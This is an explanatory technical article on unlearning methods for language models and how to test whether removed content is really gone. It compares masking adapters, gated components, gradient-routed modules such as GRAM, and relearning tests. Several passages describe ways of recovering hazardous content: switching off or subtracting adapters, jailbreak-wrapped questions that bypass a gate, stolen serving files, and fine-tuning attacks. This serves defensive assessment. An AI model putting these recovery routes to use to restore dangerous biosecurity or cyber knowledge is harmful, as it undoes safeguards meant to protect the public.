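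BLADE scores well on forgetting while its adapters are on, but switching them off brings back the answers the model gave before unlearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also had another language model grade the answers, because a model can leak a fact in a paraphrase that shares few words with the true answer. On TOFU, a one-billion-weight model scored about 0.92 out of 1 or better on a composite of low leakage, accurate retained answers and response quality. They conclude that the forgetting goes deeper than suppressing particular words, but this applies only to the model with its adapters on.

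Switching off the inserted component restores the original model, so the result tables in these papers already show the outcome in the row for the model before unlearning. For example, removing UUE's adapter from Zephyr-7B requires a recovery budget of zero and restores the model that scored 64.5% on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

Some components can also be removed in parts. GUARD-IT stores a separate vector for each cluster of documents, so deleting one cluster's entry brings back that topic, unless the question also matches a neighboring cluster, and leaves the others hidden. UUE computes one matrix per layer for the whole forget set, so removing its adapters brings back all the removed content.

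### A worked example

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows what UUE's adapter does to a single vector. Suppose that a feed-forward network outputs vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096. Retained text produces $h_R = (1, 0)$ and forbidden text produces $h_F = (0.6, 0.8)$. Retained text uses only the first direction, so the projection onto unused directions keeps only the second:

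$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the vector $b$ that reinforces the original answer equal $h_F$, which makes the target $-h_F$. Let the penalty $\lambda$ be 0.16. Then $Nh_F = (0, 0.8)$, whose squared length is 0.64, and UUE's formula gives

$$U = I - \frac{(h_F + b)(Nh_F)^\top}{0.64 + 0.16} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.2 \\ 0 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

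Multiplying each vector by $U$ shows what the adapter does:

$$U h_R = (1, 0) = h_R, \qquad U h_F = (-0.36, -0.48) = -0.6\,h_F$$

The adapter leaves the vectors for retained text unchanged. It reverses the forbidden vector and shrinks it to 60% of its length, and the later layers were never trained to answer from such a vector. If someone replaces $U$ with $I$, the later layers receive $(0.6, 0.8)$ again, because the feed-forward network still computes that vector and the adapter only changed it afterwards.

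In this example, gradually turning the adapter down first hides the forbidden vector more completely, then restores it. At strength $t$, the adapter is $I + t(U - I)$, and the forbidden vector becomes $(1 - 1.6t)\,h_F$. The factor is −0.6 at full strength, zero at $t = 0.625$, 0.2 at half strength, and 1 when the adapter is off. A tester who tried only one intermediate strength might pick one where the factor is near zero and wrongly conclude that the content was gone.

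### Merging the adapter into the weights

A developer can merge the inserted component into the backbone so that it can't be switched off separately. With UUE, this means replacing $W$, the last matrix of the feed-forward network, with $UW$.

Whether this destroys any content depends on whether $U$ has an inverse. In the example it does:

$$U^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & -1.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

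Multiplying $(-0.36, -0.48)$ by this matrix gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, the original $h_F$. Likewise, multiplying the merged matrix by $U^{-1}$ gives back $W$. The merged layer therefore holds all the information in the original layer, in different coordinates. Someone who kept a copy of the adapter can undo the merge in one step, but someone with only the merged model would have to find the correction another way, such as by further training.

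For the low-rank variant, UUE-L, that correction is small. If $U$ differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 32, then so does its inverse. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correction for one layer fits in two thin matrices with 262,144 entries in total. The corrections for the seven layers that Wang and colleagues edit take about 1.8 million numbers, in a model with seven billion weights.

A different penalty changes the picture. With $\lambda = 0.64$ instead of 0.16, the adapter in the example becomes

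$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and sends $h_F$ to $(0, 0)$. This matrix has no inverse. Two vectors that differ by any multiple of $h_F$ now give the same output, so nobody can calculate the original $W$ from the merged matrix alone. Here the merge really does lose something.

However, the merged model loses only one direction at one layer. Everything before the merged matrix is unchanged, so the neurons that produced $h_F$ still respond to forbidden text, and only multiplication by the merged matrix discards the result. In a transformer, each block also adds its output to a running total that all later blocks use, so whatever earlier blocks added about the content is still there.

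UUE's objective doesn't aim for such a loss. Its target is the antipode, and flipping a vector to point the other way keeps all the information in it. In the simplified case where $b$ equals $h$ for every forget token, the effect on each direction has a simple form. Let $\mu$ measure how far the forget set's vectors extend along one of the directions that the projection leaves free (formally, $\mu$ is an eigenvalue of $H_F H_F^\top N$). The adapter then multiplies the corresponding component by

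$$\frac{\lambda - \mu}{\lambda + \mu}$$

This factor is zero only if $\mu$ equals $\lambda$ exactly, but with thousands of directions, some may come close. If $\mu$ is within 1% of $\lambda$, the component shrinks to about half a percent of its size. Developers usually store weights in 16-bit formats that keep two to four significant digits, so rounding after the merge could accidentally erase much of what remains in a few directions. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of UUE's directions come that close.

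Merging a LoRA adapter adds $BA$ to the backbone matrix, so subtracting $BA$ removes any merged adapter, up to rounding, without inverting a matrix. If a developer publishes only the merged model, others don't have $BA$ to subtract, but anyone who has the original backbone doesn't need it. Most research models, including Zephyr-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, start from public backbones.

Merging also doesn't help if the original model keeps running alongside the merged one. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for successive unlearning requests in models that process both images and text, describes one such method, LUMoE. To avoid repeated merging while the system answers questions, LUMoE merges the required adapter into a copy of the base model and keeps the original for prompts that don't need the adapter. Any forbidden question that the routing step misses therefore goes straight to the unaltered model.

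### Adapters that first take something out of the backbone

Two LoRA methods are exceptions to exact restoration, because they change the backbone once before they train the adapter.

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, introduced the first, LoKU. They found that an ordinary LoRA adapter unlearns slowly, and suspected that its random starting values and low rank constrain it too much. LoKU therefore gives the adapter a better start. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the model's loss on the forget set compared with the retain set, using a quantity called Fisher information. It then builds a low-rank matrix $B^*A^*$ that captures the part of the backbone matrix $W$ most specific to the forget set. This part becomes the adapter's starting value, and LoKU subtracts it from the backbone:

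$$W^* = W - B^*A^*$$

At this point the model behaves as it did before, because $W^* + B^*A^* = W$. Training then changes only the adapter. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, starting this way reduced the number of passes over the forget set from 20 to 13.

Switching off a LoKU adapter leaves $W^*$, which is neither the original model nor the unlearned one. Recovering the original from $W^*$ requires the adapter's starting values, which the finished adapter no longer contains because training overwrote them.

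Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, do something similar in their method, ReGLU, but choose what to take out by looking at the layer's outputs. They look for directions along which these outputs vary a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set. If the columns of $Q$ are the 32 best such directions, the frozen backbone matrix becomes

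$$W_{\text{res}} = W_0 - QQ^\top W_0$$

This matrix can't produce any output along 32 directions, much like the singular adapter in the worked example, which loses one direction. Any output the finished model has along those 32 directions comes from the trained adapter.

With its adapter on, a ReGLU model based on Zephyr-7B scored 41.8% on WMDP biosecurity, down from 64.7%, and 28.4% on cybersecurity, down from 44.5%. Its score with the adapter off is unknown. Switching the adapter off might lower the score on hazardous questions, since the remaining backbone lacks the directions most specific to the forget set, or raise it, since the adapter's trained interference would be gone.

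Unlike with UUE, an assessor can't settle the question from either method's design, and should treat the changed backbone like any other in-place edit until someone tests it. The change is also small in the sense that, with a rank-32 adapter, each matrix in the finished model differs from the original by a matrix of rank at most 64. If the original backbone is public, this matters little to anyone who can download it.

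### The few published tests

Adapters are a common tool for unlearning, but researchers have rarely removed, scaled or merged an unlearning adapter and measured what content returned. The 2025 review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* sorts LoRA-based unlearning into three families. Its examples include adapters designed to keep successive unlearning requests from interfering with one another, and a procedure that identifies harmful knowledge and then negates it.

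Wang and colleagues do not report any test that removes UUE's adapter, briefly retrains the model, or compresses it. Xiao and colleagues report benchmark scores, ablations and timings for ReGLU. Cha and colleagues' main experiments also measure LoKU only with its adapter in place.

UUE, LoKU and ReGLU all omit the removal test. This matters little for UUE, because the result is predictable. The equations for LoKU and ReGLU don't determine the result, so it would have been informative to run the benchmark once more with the adapter off.

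Turani and colleagues ran the closest thing to a removal test of a masking component. They wrapped TOFU's forget questions in jailbreak templates and compared the model's answers with the true ones. The overlap was 0.37 with GUARD-IT's gate on and 0.63 with it off.

*Pre-Forgettable Models* (2025) reports a removal test, but for a model built the opposite way. This image classifier depends on LoRA modules and small trained inputs, called prompts, to recognize each class, and it forgets a class when the operator deletes that class's prompt. When the researchers detached the LoRA module, accuracy dropped sharply. When they did the same to an ordinary model with the same parts, as a control, accuracy stayed high because other parts of the model had absorbed some of the knowledge. A removal test can therefore show that knowledge is stored outside the part designed to hold it.

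Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of merging in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. They trained LoRA adapters to make Llama-2-7B forget either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles, merged the adapters into the weights, and then quantized the result, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. They were testing whether quantization would accidentally undo the unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight only slightly, rounding to 4 bits can give the same value as rounding the original weight. They hoped that adapters would concentrate the change into larger shifts that survive the rounding.

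On the novels, the best merged adapters cut the model's overlap with the original text, when it had to continue a passage, from 99.7 to 0 on a 100-point scale. After 4-bit quantization, the overlap was still only 0.14. The model's score on questions about the books fell from 47.1 to 0 and stayed at 0 after quantization. On the news articles, the same recipe only reduced overlap from 56.9 to 52.3, so there was little forgetting for quantization to undo.

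This test shows that forgetting from a merged adapter can survive a routine deployment step. It does not show that the content is gone, since Abitante and colleagues did not try to recover it by subtracting the adapter or training the model further. They count it as an advantage that the frozen weights keep the model's base knowledge "structurally preserved". But those weights, $W_0$, also hold the novels, so freezing them preserves the novels too.

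### Who can switch a component off

Exact restoration is a threat only if someone can switch off the inserted component or run the model without it. When a company hosts the model, the company can do this, and so can any employee with permission to change the serving software or its settings. An intruder who copies the backbone file gets the original model, as does anyone who downloads a published model that keeps the component separate.

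Users who can only send questions can't remove an adapter or set $\alpha$ to zero. Customers who fine-tune the model through the provider can't either, as long as the provider keeps the component attached during and after training. If the provider instead fine-tuned the backbone without the component, the customer would receive a model that had never undergone unlearning.

Gated components weaken this protection because the original model runs whenever the gate doesn't trigger. With GUARD-IT, the original model answered any of TOFU's forget questions that failed to trigger the gate. UUE's adapter has no gate and acts on every token, but users may still get past it with questions that lead the model to represent the topic in directions the adapter doesn't change.

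Components can also go missing by accident. An engineer might move a model to new serving software, load the backbone and forget the adapter. Nothing would crash, and the answers would be at least as fluent as before. Similarly, if a faulty update emptied GUARD-IT's vector store, no question would trigger the gate, and everyone would get the original model. Security engineers call this failing open. A provider can guard against it by refusing to serve the model unless the component is present, and by regularly sending a few test questions whose answers the component should hide.

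### Reversibility as a feature of hosted models

Developers of these methods can reasonably argue that a masking component in a hosted model is a form of access control, which is how companies protect most secrets. Users cannot switch the component off. Even a provider that edits the weights in place will often keep a copy of the original model, so the dangerous content stays on its disks too.

Being able to undo the change is also useful. A forget set may cover too much, and unlearning it may damage medical or scientific answers that users need. If the provider used an inserted component, it can correct the error in moments by switching the component off. After an in-place edit, it would have to restore an old copy of the model and repeat every later unlearning request.

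Components that mask content are a sensible choice for some purposes. They can do more than a filter that refuses to answer. GUARD-IT, for example, also makes the true answer less probable, which matters where users can see the probabilities. But if developers defend a component as access control, its safety depends on the provider's security. Scores on TOFU and WMDP measure only how well the component hides content while it is running. An assessor would need separate evidence about who can change the serving settings, how well the company protects the weight files, and whether anyone would notice if the component stopped working.

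Masking and in-place editing also differ in where the original model is kept. A provider that edits the weights can store the original copy offline, under tighter control, or delete it. With a masking component, the provider has to load the full original backbone onto every machine that answers questions. More people and software can reach it there, and anyone who steals the serving files gets the original model.

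The protection also ends if the company later publishes its weights, licenses them to a partner, or sells the business, because the hidden content goes along with the backbone. Even if nothing leaks, the difference between hiding and deleting data matters to someone who asked a company to delete their personal data, because the company can still bring it back.

A provider can keep much of the benefit of a separate adapter and reduce the exposure by using it only as a trial version. It can run the adapter separately while checking for damage to other abilities, then merge it into the model, serve only the merged model and move the original offline. Undoing a mistake would take longer because someone would have to fetch the old copy. But a thief who took the serving files could not switch the adapter off, and would have to find the correction or retrain the model to bring the content back.

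## Modules that hold the content, so that deleting them removes it

Switching off a masking component restores the original model, because the backbone learned the content before anyone tried to hide it. Developers can avoid this by directing hazardous content into a separate part of the network, the storing module, while the model is first learning it. Deleting the storing module then removes the content, because the remaining weights learned little of it.

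### Controlling which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, any text can adjust any weight, so content spreads through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing, for each piece of training text, which parts of the network may learn from it. In the simplest version, the update to a weight $w$ becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m(x)\, g(x)$$

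where $g(x)$ is the gradient from the text $x$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m(x)$ is a mask that the developer sets according to the text's label. If the mask is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual. If it is 0, the weight stays as it was, although it still helped to compute the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to write stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which were about a fifth of the stories. They added neurons to some layers, steered learning from these stories into the added neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. A very short round of fine-tuning on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion.

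A developer who can label the unwanted text could also leave it out of training, which is called *data filtering*. One reason to prefer routing is that labels are never complete. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one position in the activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. They call this effect *absorption*. Once part of a network has specialized in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly adjusts the same part. Filtering lacks this benefit, because the model learns from any unwanted text the filter misses.

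### GRAM, step by step

The most developed version for hazardous knowledge is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which researchers at AE Studio built with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start with an untrained transformer and add small groups of neurons to the feed-forward network in every layer, one group for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). Their main experiment has four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialized or proprietary code. Each layer computes

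$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{5} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the general network, $E_2$ to $E_5$ are the four added groups, and each switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1. In UUE, switching off the adapter leaves the full signal in place. Here, setting a switch to 0 subtracts something from the signal.

When the model trains on ordinary text, the general weights always learn. On a fifth of these batches, GRAM also turns on one module at random, so that general performance doesn't come to depend on which modules are present. When the model trains on text labeled as virology, it predicts with the general weights and the virology module, and the other three modules take no part. The virology module always learns from this text, but the general weights are frozen at least some of the time.

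The main text of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiment, however, Roland and colleagues froze them on only half of these batches, and in a smaller experiment with children's stories on 70%. They did this because freezing the weights more often makes the model weaker. In a series of runs on the stories, they varied the share of batches on which the general weights could learn. When the weights could learn on none of them, the model was weaker both on general text and on the topics it was supposed to keep. When they could learn on all of them, it performed better on both, but the deleted topics came back almost completely after brief fine-tuning. A developer who adopts GRAM has to choose a share between these extremes, and an assessor should ask what it is.

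After training, the operator sets each switch. Four switches allow 16 configurations from one training run, from a model with none of the four categories to a model with all of them. GRAM does not choose modules based on a question's wording, so unlike GUARD-IT, it has no gate that an unusually worded question could bypass.

### How GRAM compares with never learning the content

The natural standard is a model trained on filtered data, which plays the part of the reference model. Roland and colleagues compare models by *compute ratio*. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on everything, falls during training. For any other model, they then find the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss, as a fraction of its full training:

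$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training steps the ordinary model needed to reach this loss}}{\text{training steps the ordinary model needed to reach its final loss}}$$

A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. It does not mean that 60% of the subject knowledge remains, because much of what a model needs to predict any text is general knowledge of language.

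In the story experiment, the models had 26 million weights and learned from two million stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules. To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text samples from each deleted topic.

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics deleted | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (separate models) | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
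| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a trained model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words when it meets forbidden text. After the recovery attempt, its model nearly matched the ordinary model again. The filtered models also improved, from 0.780 to 0.870, but all of that was new learning because they had never seen these topics. GRAM improved by the same amount, so this test gives no sign that its general weights had kept hidden knowledge of the deleted topics.

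The high ratios in the filtered row show that a story topic is not much like hazardous knowledge. A model can predict stories about aliens fairly well without having read any, because most of their words are common in children's stories.

In the main experiment, which is closer to the real problem, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four dual-use categories. Each module had 49 million weights. Averaged over five configurations (no module switched on, or one of the four), GRAM matched the filtered models on general text and on both the kept and deleted categories. It needed one training run, compared with five for filtering.

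To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on 512 passages from each deleted category, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of what the category contributed to training. They trained for up to 200 epochs and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly undid MaxEnt's forgetting. This is a small amount of fine-tuning, and the researchers say it represents a limited attacker. They expect more fine-tuning to partly recover the content even from filtered models.

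Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and for both methods the gap between the ordinary model and the model without the deleted categories widened as models grew. Recovery by fine-tuning also became weaker. But the recovery budget stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so the budget fell from about a fifth of the text the smallest model had originally seen on each category to about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the added resistance therefore comes from the attacker having less data relative to the original training data. The results for the 2-billion and 5-billion models also come from a single training run each.

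The compute ratio only compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that larger models are still better at the forgotten capabilities in absolute terms. So a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of skill in virology can't infer from a falling ratio that a larger model is safer.

### When a LoRA adapter stores the content

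LoRA adapters can also serve as the modules that hold the content. In the comparison above, Roland and colleagues pretrained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained one adapter for each dual-use category. Deleting an adapter removed its category's content about as well as GRAM did. They also built a version of GRAM with LoRA adapters in place of the added neurons, and the results barely changed. The training procedure mattered much more than the type of module added.

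A LoRA adapter may therefore mask content or store it, depending on what the backbone learned before the developer attached it.

With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, whereas combining all four adapters made the model worse in every category. GRAM also did better than the adapters when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. They let every part of GRAM learn from the unlabeled text, and treated it as general text for the other methods. With all modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the dual-use categories was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and for the adapters. However, they removed labels at random, and real labeling errors are unlikely to be random. A virology classifier will tend to miss passages that don't look like virology, and absorption may work less well on those.

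### Selective Gradient Masking and wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied labeling errors more directly with an earlier method, Selective Gradient Masking. It adds no neurons. In each block of the transformer, it reserves a few of the existing ones for the unwanted content, along with one *attention head* (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens). It then treats training text in three ways:

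- Text labeled as unwanted passes through the whole network, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- Text that is certainly harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no confident label trains everything in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

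To measure what leaks through wrong labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to remove, and left some of the Spanish text unlabeled. With a fifth of it unlabeled, the model's general weights could learn from 144 million Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In this sense, less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked, whereas all of it would have leaked with a filter. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

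The second experiment used real labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, relying on Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which often misses biology inside articles on other subjects. They compared the method with a weak filter that drops only the biology articles, and a strict one that also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. Then they fine-tuned each model on a half-and-half mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

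| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of a training set of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens. Undoing RMU took about a tenth as much biology text, and undoing Selective Gradient Masking took about two thirds as much. An attacker who needs two thirds as much is close to teaching the model biology from the beginning, which is what removal should require.

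But the tie with the strict filter slightly overstates how well the masked model resists recovery, because that model was also somewhat worse at everything else, which slows any later learning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at the same level of general ability, its recovery in the later stages resembled that of the weakly filtered model.

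On general subjects, the method's slower learning was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training computation. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the loss was equivalent to 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Because only a small part of the network learned from biology text, the full model was poor at biology even before deletion, performing like an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. This is a drawback for developers who want to offer the full model to trusted users. Looser masks recovered much of the lost biology ability while still giving strong forgetting after deletion. Roland and colleagues face the same tradeoff when they decide how often to freeze GRAM's general weights.

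### Separating single documents

Four categories suit hazardous knowledge, but a privacy or copyright request may concern one document among millions, too many for a developer to give each its own module. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) solve this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* by letting documents share neurons. In each layer of a model with a billion weights, 500 neurons learn from all text, and 8,000 others are set aside for particular sources. Each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles uses its own random set of 100 of these 8,000 neurons, generated from the article's title. To unlearn an article, the operator stops using its set.

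Facts that appeared only in that article then largely disappeared, while facts it shared with others remained, much as in a model retrained without the article. In a second experiment, with the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning taught the model the removed content no faster than it taught a model that had never seen the books, but it undid NPO within ten steps.

This design makes it harder to say when content has been deleted. When the operator stops using an article's neurons, their weights stay in the file, and someone with the weights and the code that generates the set of neurons from the article's title could switch the article back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead set those neurons to zero permanently. But each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles, so every permanent deletion also damages a little of what the model learned from others. About 55 deletions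 would remove half the pool, so permanent deletion works for occasional requests, but a steady stream of them would badly degrade the model.

Grimes, Kuo and colleagues apply the idea to fine-tuning in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (accepted by the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026). Memory adapters confine what the model learns from each document to a separate small set of added weights. An operator can then remove any combination of documents, handle later requests without extra work, and include a document when answering one user but exclude it when answering another. Grimes and colleagues report strong results on TOFU.

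Memory adapters suit companies that fine-tune a model on customer records and later have to delete some of those records. Deleting adapter weights doesn't remove content that the backbone learned in pretraining. If a real document also appeared in the pretraining data, deleting its adapter weights would remove only what fine-tuning added. TOFU can't test for this because the authors in its dataset are fictitious.

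### Moving content out after training

An older method, from *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2022), shows why the timing matters. It removes content from image classifiers in a way that allows the content to be restored. For example, a company might have to stop using some images during a copyright dispute and be allowed to use them again later. The method splits an already trained network in two. A *deposit module*, a trimmed copy of the early layers with about 20% of the original network's weights, learns to recognize the images in question. Meanwhile, the main network trains on random labels for those images, and a second term in the loss pushes its internal features away from the original ones.

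To restore the content, the operator adds the outputs back together:

$$\tilde{T}(x) = g\big(T(x)\big) + \bar g\big(T_{\text{late}}(T_r(x))\big)$$

Here $T$ is the main network, $T_r$ is the deposit module, and $T_{\text{late}}$ is the late layers that both share. The filter $g$ keeps the scores for the retained classes, and $\bar g$ keeps those for the removed classes. This step needs no data or further training.

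The deposit module resembles one of GRAM's modules, but deleting it gives much weaker assurance that the content is gone. The original network learned to recognize the images in the ordinary way, so the content was already spread through its weights. Fine-tuning on random labels is meant to remove it from the main network, but this is an in-place edit that leaves the late layers unchanged. Deleting the deposit module destroys one good copy of the content, and a recovery test is needed to check whether the main network still holds another. The same caution applies to later methods of this kind, such as *Knowledge Externalization* (Li et al., 2026), which moves concepts out of a trained image-and-text model into separate memory tokens that restore them when added back.

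### What a storing module can't do

A developer has to choose the removable content before the model learns it. GRAM's categories are fixed before pretraining, so it can't be used on existing models or for dangers that nobody had thought of when training started. Ghosal and colleagues likewise describe requests that match no predefined source as an open problem.

A saved copy of the module is enough to restore everything it held. GRAM is meant to let a vetted laboratory use virology knowledge that the public doesn't get, so the provider keeps the modules on its servers, and a thief who takes the complete model gets all of the content. In that setting, GRAM is a form of access control, like a masking component. It fails more safely, though, because accidentally leaving out the virology module removes knowledge from the deployed model, while leaving out a masking component exposes it. The larger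 difference is that a developer who publishes the weights can delete the modules first, and nothing in the released file will switch them back on.

The evidence for these methods is also narrow. Roland and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues, measured how well models predict the next token of text on a subject, not whether they could answer questions or help with a task. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Nobody yet knows how the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant would affect GRAM's separation. Roland and colleagues say it could strengthen or weaken it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

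Some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from general knowledge. Much of the knowledge that makes virology dangerous is also general biology, and if permitted uses require it in the general weights, neither routing nor filtering will keep it out. The same overlap limits UUE's projection.

A capable model might also rebuild deleted knowledge from documents that a user puts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be open to this, as filtering is. When a reader raised the point about GRAM on the forum LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues had posted their work, the reply was that an attacker would have to supply very large amounts of material, and that a provider could watch for it. A provider can do so only while it runs the model, because nobody monitors the prompts of a model that people have downloaded.

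## Testing removal by further training

When unlearning edits a model's weights in place, assessors have no separate component to switch off or delete. They therefore use a *relearning test*, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the forgotten content it then produces. If this brief training restores much of the content, most of it was probably still in the weights.

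A test that uses further training has to distinguish content that the training recovered from content that it taught, and many published tests can't do this.

### Why training on the forgotten facts proves little

The simplest relearning test is to train the model on the forget set itself. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested their adapter method, BLADE, by training the unlearned TOFU models for one pass over the forget set and comparing their scores before and after. BLADE and a competing method both did badly.

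But TOFU's forget set contains the answers, so BLADE's loss doesn't show how much of the content was hidden in the model and how much was newly learned. Deeb and Roger describe the problem as a missing baseline. If a model regains its old accuracy after 50 training steps, whether that is fast depends on how many steps a model that never learned the facts would need.

A reference model supplies that baseline if the tester gives it the same training. *UNO* (2025) applies this control to image generators that had unlearned one kind of image. It divides each unlearned model's gain by the gain of a model retrained without those images, so a value above 1 means the unlearned model had a head start. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less than the retrained one learned, but on celebrity faces every one regained more, so a method that looks safe on one data set may fail on another.

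Relearning alone is hard to interpret without the same control. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers learned to recognize a forgotten class again from synthetic images, without any of the original data. This suggests that the network's internal features still separated the forgotten class from the others, which could happen even if the network had not memorized its training images. A gap between the unlearned classifier and one that never saw the class is stronger evidence.

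Deeb and Roger's test mostly avoids the expense of pretraining a reference model.

### Splitting the forgotten facts into two groups

Deeb and Roger start from facts so unrelated that knowing all but one of them would not help anyone guess the last. They split these facts at random into two groups, T and V, unlearn both, then fine-tune the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. Since learning T doesn't help the model guess V, any large rise in accuracy on V must come from information that was still in the weights.

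For example, T might include the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975), and V the year the arcade game *Pac-Man* came out (1980). Nobody can work out the second from the first. The test assumes that unlearning methods hide all the facts in much the same way, for instance by making the model answer badly whenever someone asks for a date. Training on T weakens that tendency, which uncovers V as well.

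Deeb and Roger state the goal as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $U$ is the unlearning method, which the developer applies to both groups. The attacker has the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and chooses the attack that gives the highest accuracy on V. The best unlearning method, $U^*$, minimizes that accuracy on average over random splits. A high score on V after fine-tuning on T proves that the information was still in the weights, but fine-tuning is only one possible attack, so a better one might recover the information even when the score is low.

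They built four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Data set | Content | How the model learned it | Why T doesn't teach V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining | The events are unrelated |
| MMLU | General exam questions | Pretraining | T and V come from different subject categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | A filtered version of WMDP | Pretraining | The filter removes near-duplicates and questions that test skills |
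| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented names | Fine-tuning, before unlearning | The years are random |

WMDP had to be filtered because it contains pairs of questions that differ only in wording. If one question of a pair were in T and the other in V, training on T would teach the model the answer to the question in V.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and training on statements that gave wrong answers as if they were true. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions for the relearning test, so that a method couldn't pass by suppressing one format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5%.

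RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts more than training on wrong answers did. On all three sets of pretrained facts, fine-tuning on T then brought accuracy on V back close to its original level. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this. On the Years questions, fine-tuning still recovered the dates when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%. The need to preserve other abilities therefore doesn't explain why these methods fail to remove content.

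### What the 88% figure measures

Deeb and Roger summarize each result as a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. The paper's abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the formula divides by the original model's accuracy after the same training. This is fairer because practice on multiple-choice questions can improve any model's test-taking, whether or not it has forgotten anything.

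The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on four-option questions, so if the original model scored 80%, the recovery rate would be about 31% even if further training recovered nothing.

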